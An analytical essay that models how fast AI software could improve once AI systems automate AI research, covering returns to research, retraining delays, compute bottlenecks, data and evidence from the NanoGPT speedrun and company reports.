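Fast catch-up progress matters for regulation whatever happens at the frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering compute thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

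Distillation can also help a leading company indirectly. The company can train a model that is too expensive for everyday use, distil it into a smaller, cheaper one, and use the chips this saves for experiments. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute on the smaller model and may eventually make it better than the larger one.

Epoch AI said in a February 2026 essay that the best models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data the more likely explanation, but doesn't estimate how much of the improvement developers could have added to models they had already trained.

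## How fast such gains could add up

Suppose a developer has five better methods ready to apply to its best model. Each improves the model as much as 1.5 times the training compute would have, and takes two days of further training. If the gains multiply, ten days of training give

$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6.$$

At 2.7 times a year, the estimate for progress in pretraining methods, a gain of that size takes about two years.

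The methods may overlap, however. Suppose each one adds half as much as the one before on a logarithmic scale, so the first multiplies effective compute by 1.5, the second by $1.5^{1/2}$, and so on. The total is then

$$1.5^{1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16} \approx 2.2.$$

More methods of this kind would hardly help. The exponents never add up to more than 2, so even a hundred methods would give less than $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The little evidence available is mixed. Two of AlphaCode's six additions produced nearly all the gain, but LATS and ReAct lost nothing when combined.

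The ten days also leave out research. If a team needs two weeks to find and test each method and works on one at a time, the five methods take 80 days. In general, if each change multiplies effective compute by $g$ and takes $R$ days of research and $D$ days of training, effective compute doubles every

$$(R + D)\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}\ \text{days}.$$

With $g = 1.5$ and two days of training per change, doubling takes 3.4 days if the research is already done, 27 days if each change needs two weeks of research, and 106 days if each needs two months. Several teams working in parallel would shorten these times. But once training takes only two days, speeding it up saves little time, and the pace depends almost entirely on research. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore usually assume that AI systems do the research.

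### When AI systems do the research

In their article for Forethought, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two copies of the system. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies will also need two months, and the pace of progress stays the same. If it takes more, progress slows down; six papers, for example, would take three months. If it takes fewer, progress speeds up; three papers would take a month and a half.

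Returns to software research, or $r$, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles when it improves by as much as would be gained from running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The improvement can be a smarter model or one that needs less compute to run.

To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. But by then the AI workforce has also doubled, so

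$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If $r$ is 1, the ratio is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Starting from a doubling time of 30 days, the next ones take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If $r$ is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so after the first 30 days the next ones take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 81 days, but some limit on how good software can be would stop them.

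Software can still improve dramatically within a year if $r$ is below 1. With $r$ at 0.7, it improves about 30-fold in the first ten months because the starting pace is already so fast.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the human research effort grows. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. The computer science workforce grew by roughly 7% a year, so $r$ is about $28/7 = 4$, though they warn that this figure is especially shaky.

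The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures upwards. Better post-training and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better pretraining, which could as much as double $r$. Improvements that let a model do new things, rather than just do old things more efficiently, could double it again. Their best guess for $r$ under recent conditions was about 1 to 4.

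They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because experiments need compute and past researchers had more of it every year. Each larger generation of hardware also gave those researchers new, easy ideas to find, since nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. The final range runs from below 1 to above it, so progress could either slow down or speed up.

Other writers question the data behind such estimates. Three well-known results find that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 6 to 8 months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence. It calls the two results about training misleading and attributes the third, about the cost of running models, mostly to distillation. Past progress is also a poor guide to what researchers could achieve when compute stops growing, because some methods, described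 by Epoch AI, help more at larger scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain because of weak data and badly specified models.

None of these estimates isolates warm-started improvements. The image-recognition figure, which Eth and Davidson rely on most, measures how much less compute it takes to train a new system from scratch. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suggest that returns to post-training might diminish strongly if the base model stays the same. In that case, $r$ for improvements to an existing model would be lower than $r$ for software as a whole.

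### Instant upgrades, continued training and fresh starts

The formula for doubling times assumes that a discovery immediately improves every AI researcher. In a March 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson asks how much slower progress would be if discoveries took effect only after training. The slowdown depends on how much of the model's earlier training can be kept.

- **Instant upgrade:** the discovery makes the whole model better at once. Davidson gives better prompts, tools and ways of running the model as examples, and thinks fine-tuning may belong here too.
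- **Continued training:** the discovery makes each new training operation worth more. The developer keeps training the same model, and the new training adds to the old.
- **Fresh start:** the developer discards the old training and pretrains a new model with the better method.

The note's title is a question about retraining "from scratch", but its "with retraining" spreadsheet simulates continued training. Davidson says that Ege Erdil, who has worked on Epoch AI's estimates of $r$, made a version in which training starts from scratch, but Davidson doesn't give its results.

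In Davidson's scenario, a developer has just spent 100 days and $10^{29}$ operations training a model that can do all AI research. In the continued-training version, it then uses half of that compute for research and half for further training. Let $T$ be the model's total effective training compute, $A$ the efficiency of the latest training methods and $E$ the cumulative research effort, all set to 1 on the first day. With time in days, his description amounts to

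$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{A}{200}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{T}{60}, \qquad A = E^r.$$

The 200 is the number of days half the chips would need to repeat the original training with the original methods. The 60 is the number of days cumulative research would take to double if the AI researchers never improved. But they improve in proportion to $T$, so better methods lead to a better model, which finds further methods sooner.

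Progress is slow at first because the original 100 days of training make up most of the model's total effective compute for the first two months, and better methods don't increase the value of that earlier training. By Davidson's account, new training is four times as efficient after 60 days as it was at the start, but the model's total effective compute is only 1.6 times the original. After 100 days, the total is 2.5 times the original.

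According to the note's text, effective training compute has grown 100-fold after 200 days, but its table gives $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ operations, which is only 13 times the starting figure. The table looks right, because with $r$ at 1.5 the equations also give about 13-fold growth by day 200 and don't reach 100-fold until around day 285.

Davidson measures the length of the process as the time until software becomes infinite. No real system would reach that point, but the measure makes scenarios easy to compare. He describes each scenario by $N = r/(r-1)$, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles.

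| $N$ | Equivalent $r$ | Instant upgrades | Continued training after a 100-day first run | Continued training after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The last row also starts with software doubling every half month, compared with more than a month in the others, so $r$ alone doesn't explain its speed. The note's table for the 30-day run labels $N$ as if it were $r$, but its times for instant upgrades match those in the first table, so the two labels must refer to the same quantity.

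If the first training run takes 100 days, the process takes about three times as long with continued training as with instant upgrades. Davidson concludes that the process would probably take more than ten months, unless training runs are already much shorter by then or gains that need no retraining turn out to be large.

### Six doublings instead of five

A separate calculation in the same note gives a much smaller delay. Davidson's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. If every new generation of AI also has to be trained from scratch, the overall pace doubles only when training takes half as long too.

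A developer can shorten training runs by giving up some improvement. When training becomes twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. This uses up one doubling of software, so the overall pace doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios. If the pace of research would otherwise double with every doubling of software, the need to retrain means that each doubling of pace takes two doublings of software.

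In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because training runs can keep getting shorter in this way.

One calculation adds 20% to the time and the other triples it, mainly because they start from different situations. The calculation with six doublings assumes that developers keep shortening their training runs as progress speeds up. By the time software progress is ten times as fast as today, a three-month run would take about nine days. The spreadsheet starts at roughly that pace, but with a model that has just taken 100 days to train. When Davidson reduced the first run to 30 days, the slowdown for $N = 3$ fell from about threefold to twofold.

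Which result is more relevant therefore depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. If it happens gradually, developers have time and reason to shorten their training runs, but if it comes as a surprise, they start with a model that took months to train. The two calculations are also not a good check on each other, because one counts doublings when each generation is trained from scratch and the other counts months when training continues on the same model.

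Both calculations could be off in practice. The first relies on spreading training over enough chips to finish in half the time, and Davidson says that retraining could slow progress much more if this isn't possible. It also treats research and training as alternating steps. Because the two actually overlap, its estimate of the delay is too high.

Some forecasts ignore the delay almost entirely. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that developers can use better algorithms to train better systems almost immediately. It supports AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which speed-ups reach 100 times. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that these speed-ups have to include the time spent training the AIs. At that speed, work that takes 100 days today would have to take one day.

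### How much past training holds a model back

In the continued-training model, the opening example of five quick changes is impossible. If the methods stay the same, two more days of training add only 2% to the effective compute of a model that has already had 100 days. For those two days to add 50%, each new operation would have to be worth 25 old ones. The next change would be harder still, because it would have to raise a larger total by half.

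But the measured gains from post-training don't follow this rule. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning improved its model's maths far more than a few percent of extra training would suggest, because the earlier training helped the new method. Such improvements are more like instant upgrades with a delay of a few days. While such gains last, Davidson's figure of five months is a better guide than his figure of 16.

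Such gains may not continue for long. If the base model limits what later training can achieve, successive gains shrink, as in the series that never passes 2.25, and the developer has to wait for its next pretraining run.

Developers can get the same gains again by applying the same methods to each new base model. Over several generations, though, their finished models will improve no faster than the base models unless researchers keep finding new methods. Suppose the methods make any base model 2.2 times as good. A developer applies them to its current model, then pretrains a better model and applies them again. The first application makes the finished model 2.2 times as good as its base, and the second only maintains that ratio.

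Many of the methods AI researchers find may also be impossible to add to a finished model, and would have to wait until developers train a new one from scratch. Suppose the researchers find enough improvements to make software twice as good every month, and half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, can go into the existing model. After six months, they have found a 64-fold improvement, but the model has improved only 8-fold. The remaining factor of 8 is still in research results and small experiments.

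The backlog weakens the feedback loop, because an improvement that isn't in the model can't help it do research. If cumulative research would improve software by $E^r$ but only a share $w$ of the logarithmic gain reaches the model, the model improves by $E^{wr}$. Between fresh starts, the condition for accelerating progress is therefore

$$wr > 1.$$

If $r$ is 1.2, more than 83% of the gain has to be suitable for a warm start, but if $r$ is 3, just over a third is enough. Nobody has measured $w$. It probably varies a lot, since DeepSeek could add sparse attention to all its old weights, while Upstage had to discard nearly all of its old weights.

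When the developer does pretrain again, the new model gets the whole backlog of improvements at once, so its ability rises in a large step. How much the developer gives up to do this depends on when it happens. On day 60 of Davidson's scenario, when new training is four times as efficient as at the start, a fresh run on the same half of the chips would need 50 days just to match the original model. By then, continued training would have brought the old model to about three times its original effective compute.

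That comparison assumes that the old weights benefit fully from every new method. If a heavily modified model's performance levels off too low, as OpenAI Five's did, the developer will need to train a new model from scratch sooner than the equations imply, and 16 months would be too short for methods that require this.

Eth and Davidson argue that if training becomes the bottleneck, the field will have strong incentives to look for ways around it. An AI workforce that can test thousands of ideas could concentrate on those that can be applied to existing weights, which would raise $w$. However strong the incentives, there may not be enough such ideas.

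Old training also matters less over time. By day 200 of Davidson's scenario, the original $10^{29}$ operations make up less than 8% of the total, and nearly all of the model's effective compute comes from training with better methods. Past training slows progress most in the first few months, which matters for estimating how far a hidden model could get in half a year.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

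Davidson and Houlden used a fuller model to estimate how much AI progress might fit into a single year. They assume that AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that the company's compute stays the same from then on. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen within a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

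A year of progress here means the progress that software and compute together produce in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributes half. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of overall progress in one year would require six years' worth of software progress.

They also allow for the difficulty of dividing research among more workers. If doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research $p$ times, the ratio of successive doubling times becomes

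$$2^{\,p(1/r - 1)}.$$

The simpler formula is the case where $p = 1$, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 0.3, because researchers get in one another's way and experiments still need compute. A low $p$ makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. The table shows how long five doublings of software would take if the first took 30 days.

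| $r$ | With $p = 1$ | With $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 296 days | 181 days |
| 1 | 150 days | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 121 days | 140 days |
| 3 | 73 days | 116 days |

Their central estimate of $r$ is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from the same image-recognition data as Eth and Davidson, then make five adjustments.

| Consideration | Estimate of $r$ after it |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
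| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the first adjustment, which doubles $r$. Davidson and Houlden base it on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. If this adjustment were dropped and the others kept in the same proportions, $r$ would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. As a check, they estimate $r$ from efficiency gains alone and get 1 to 2, but that calculation leaves out all three downward adjustments.

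Kokotajlo and Lifland think the doubling is too small. They argue that better algorithms can produce abilities that older ones would never reach with any amount of compute, just as a human chess champion could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. They estimate that $r$ is about 4. They guess that automating a median researcher at a leading company takes ten years of human research, and matching the best one takes five more. Those five years add about 0.6 doublings of cumulative research, and they think the better AI would make research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings of research speed. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives $r$. If the second step took ten years, $r$ would be 2.3. They published a new model in December 2025 and added a warning that the old forecast relied heavily on intuition.

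Davidson and Houlden's result depends less on acceleration than these disagreements suggest. They expect full automation to make software progress 8 times as fast as before, with a range from 2 to 32. Even if the pace then stayed constant, one year would bring eight years of software progress at the old pace, or four years of overall progress, which is already more than three.

With Davidson and Houlden's central values, software doubles every 11 days at first. The doubling time falls only to about 10 days before it starts to rise, because $r$ declines as software nears its limits and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. Six years of software progress then take about ten months. The forecast depends mostly on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research and how long that pace lasts. Both estimates are largely guesses, and Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope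 calculation.

They also tested the effect of retraining, using the rule that adds one doubling of software before the pace can double. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 57% with retraining and 56% without. The rule makes progress both speed up and slow down more gradually, which helps explain why the effect is so small. But unlike Davidson's spreadsheet, the test doesn't start just after a long training run has finished, so it provides little evidence about a company that automates research suddenly. The model also doesn't separate post-training from pretraining.

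Suppose AI systems already do all the research and have enough compute for their experiments, and the developer does no fresh pretraining for a year. Suppose also that half of the logarithmic gain from each discovery can go into an existing model, though the half is an invented figure. If the other inputs take Davidson and Houlden's central values, the first doubling of the model's software takes roughly 23 days, and each later one takes about 15% longer than the last, even before $r$ starts to fall. That gives about nine doublings in the year, equivalent to a little over a year of overall AI progress at recent rates.

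## Whether research can keep pace on a fixed stock of chips

The estimate of nine doublings in a year assumes that AI researchers have all the compute they need for experiments. They may run short on a fixed stock of chips, because finding a warm-started improvement usually means testing many ideas that don't work.

### What experiments cost

By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and similar ones for Chinese companies and the Olmo 3 models.

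If warm-started improvements need experiments in the same proportion, a change that takes two days to apply would first need 18 days of experiments on the whole cluster. Five such changes would take 100 days instead of ten, and fifty would take nearly three years. The real proportion could be very different, because the 90% covers every kind of experiment and nobody has published a figure for post-training alone.

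AI researchers could choose better experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. Sceptics reply that even if a company wastes no computing time, its chips still limit how many experiments it can run. They add that each new idea takes more experiments to find as the easy ones run out, so progress slows however many AI researchers there are.

### How far extra researchers can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies a common one to AI research:

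$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is the amount of research work, all set to 1 today. $\alpha$ is the weight on compute relative to research work, and $\rho$ determines how easily one can replace the other.

If $\rho$ is negative, fixed compute caps the pace of progress. As $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero and $Y$ approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.2$, the cap is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so even unlimited work by AI researchers could make progress only 32 times as fast as today. The table shows the pace for several amounts of research work, with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

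| Research work, compared with today | Pace if $\rho = -0.4$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace if $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Economists' estimates for different parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

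The ceiling also depends heavily on $\alpha$, which Davidson sets at 0.5 throughout. With $\rho$ at −0.2, the ceiling is 6 if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and about 410 if $\alpha$ is 0.3. A company with plenty of chips but too few good researchers would therefore gain far more from automated research than one in the opposite position.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The studies compare workplaces where the ratio of workers to equipment varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research work thousands of times over. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI systems doing research could also become smarter and think faster. The median guess from eight AI researchers in a survey was that making everyone at a company as good as its best employee would speed up progress sixfold. Industries can also replace one input with another more easily when they have years to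 reorganise, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their work in days.

More importantly, Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so developers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. He argues that if progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed down.

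Josephson (2025) gives a reasonable reply in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI. An experiment that a leading company calls small may now use dozens or hundreds of top chips, which would have been enormous a few years ago. Medium-sized experiments may have been good enough all along, even though companies kept making them bigger. On a fixed stock of chips, a company could make them bigger only by running fewer of them.

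Davidson also points out that only one route has to work, so if large experiments become a bottleneck, developers can turn to small ones, better scaffolding or better data. He thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. "Largely unaffected" seems slightly overstated, because in the table the results for the two ends of his range already differ threefold at 1,000 times today's research work.

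He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress predicts strong bottlenecks but still puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%, which is within his range.

### What companies' spending shows

Data from AI companies could in principle settle how well researchers can replace compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this test to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

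They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, $1/(1-\rho)$. A value above 1 means that one can easily replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either holds back research. The estimate from their basic version was 2.58, which implies that extra researchers could make up for missing compute.

Then they measured compute by how many experiments of the largest size it could run. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

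Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments. Their results would be the same with any other constant ratio, but if the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio in effect holds the number of large experiments constant.

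### Ideas that pay off only at scale

More compute can make an idea more valuable as well as making it easier to test, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. They swapped modern components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency from an LSTM to a modern transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold, so the gains overlapped.

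Gundlach and colleagues next trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while the transformer components invented after 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size. They then extrapolated these trends to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
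|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Adding the better balance between model size and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, brings this to 88%.

These figures involve a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the 352 assumes that the trend continues through a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. The total also falls short, by a factor of 6.5, of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research estimated for the same years. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

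If the result is roughly right, the usual growth rates can show rapid progress even when a company has no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. Its efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because they estimate that the design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

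Some ideas work at any scale. Josephson's team tested several on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three of them (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention) gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. That would help a company that can't get more chips, but Josephson puts the transformer's gain at large scale at 10x to 50x or more. The team tested only one small model and relied on published work to judge which other ideas need scale.

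A company that runs only small experiments can also easily miss ideas that depend on scale. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did almost nothing for its smallest models, so such a company might have given up on one of the most important methods of recent years.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a higher set of estimates from the same research and concludes that progress would have been roughly half as fast if training runs had never grown. With runs held at $10^{18}$ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even that slower pace came almost entirely from the transformer, and a company can't count on another invention like it.

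The same notes give a reason for optimism about research on fixed compute. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing today would be working at a scale that researchers have only just reached, where they may not yet have found the best ideas. If so, past progress at a fixed small scale would be a poor guide to the company's prospects, though nobody knows how many ideas are left to find at the new scale.

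### Progress from better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may have contributed more than model design. Training the leading open model designs of 2019 to 2025 on the leading public data sets of those years, in different combinations, separates the two effects. At $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gives a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. The two gains are largely independent, so a developer doesn't need the latest design to benefit from the latest data.

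Those results come from small models and ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Careful filtering probably helps a small model most, because it has little room for useless text. Forethought's notes on scale cite a paper claiming that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Better designs also made it possible to train very large models, a benefit that small-scale comparisons can't show.

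Epoch AI's newsletter essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. The essay suggests that better environments alone might be enough for a software explosion, though its author doesn't know how likely that is. Gains from data could also depend on scale.

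For warm-started improvements, data has an advantage over architecture. A developer can train an existing model on good examples or practice tasks without changing its architecture, and can see after a while whether they help. AI researchers could run many such tests without deep insight.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Data about AI research should be easier to get than data about most jobs, since AI companies' employees and AI systems produce code and experimental results every day.

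### Testing a change on the finished model

The studies of scale concern pretraining, where a full-size test means training a very large model from scratch. A developer can test a warm-started change directly on its best finished model, so it doesn't have to guess from small models whether the change will still work on a large one.

This means full-size experiments need much less chip time. If testing a change takes 2% of the chip time of a full-size pretraining experiment, a developer can run fifty such tests with the chip time of one pretraining experiment, and an early check may take far less. When DeepSeek converted its model to sparse attention, the brief warm-up was enough to show whether the new component had learned to imitate the old attention.

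In Whitfill and Wu's model, reducing the compute needed for every experiment by a constant factor lets the company run more experiments, but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the number of experiments still stops growing when the number of chips does. For a forecast of the next six months, though, the higher limit on experiments could be all that matters.

A short test can also be misleading. OpenAI Five kept working after each change to its network but ended up well below the system OpenAI trained from scratch. Upcycled models start with an advantage that fades with further training, so a two-day test would tend to overstate their benefit. If a change helps only slightly, the developer has to repeat the test to be sure the gain isn't chance, and then check that the change still works alongside the others.

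OpenAI's recent history suggests that large gains are possible without a new base model. Analysts at SemiAnalysis say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came entirely from post-training. If they are right, the findings about pretraining don't cover most of what drove progress at one of the leading companies. However, OpenAI was rapidly increasing its compute for reinforcement learning during those months, so its record doesn't show how much it could have improved its models with a fixed amount.

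Reinforcement learning may well depend on scale too. In its notes, Forethought considers this likely because small models gain little from reinforcement learning, but it found no experiment that settles the question. These poor results matter less to a company that already has a large model.

### How much research AI already does

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which human and AI researchers can be compared on the same problem. Contestants use eight chips to train a language model with about 124 million weights to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

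Most of that speedup came from known ideas. Techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work multiplied the speed by another 3, and new inventions by another 1.6. A system that was good at finding and applying other people's ideas could therefore have achieved a lot. But some of the inventions were useful outside the contest. Developers later used Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights during training, in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

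AI agents share the credit with human partners for four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026. The agents made calculations on the chip more efficient and adjusted training settings. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. None of the four records relied on a deep new idea, but neither did many recent human records, and four cases are too few for a comparison. Nobody has published how much help the agents had, how often they failed or how much compute they used.

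The contest is also close to ideal for automated research. Each attempt takes minutes and is scored objectively by time, so experiments are hardly a bottleneck. Because the contest covers only pretraining of a small model, success in it doesn't show that AI can find good changes for a large model that has already been trained.

Companies make stronger claims about their own work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose what to research.

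### Whether progress has sped up

AI can do much more of the research without making models improve much faster. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Automating 26% of the work may not be enough. If AI did that share instantly and the human researchers moved to the other 74%, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast, assuming every part of the work is essential. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half of the work.

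The limit is looser if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this case. If AI can do a share $a$ of research tasks and its labour is unlimited, research can go at most

$$(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as fast as with people alone, where $\sigma$ measures how well one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, a share of 26% gives a maximum of about 2.2. Anthropic's figure isn't a direct measure of $a$, because leading a project under supervision is different from doing it alone, but a rise from 1% to 26% is clearly compatible with modest acceleration.

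Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The estimate is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

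Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call this calibration a very loose first draft. They discuss many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed falls to 50.5% of the original amount, so the whole process becomes about twice as efficient. Further work on the same step can save almost no more compute, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step.

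They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as running models more efficiently or getting better performance out of an existing model. It should help less with architecture, where a proper test takes a lot of compute. Warm-started improvements are mostly in the first group, so they could speed up before the rest of AI research does and run out while the developer is still waiting for a better base model.

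Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more repetition and waste. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits Davidson and Houlden's assumption that doubling the number of researchers falls well short of doubling the pace of research.

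Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, separates two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. The range of research tasks AI can do has to grow quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will slow the whole process. The work AI can do per unit of compute also has to grow quickly enough, because the company must spread the same compute over more and more tasks as AI takes them on.

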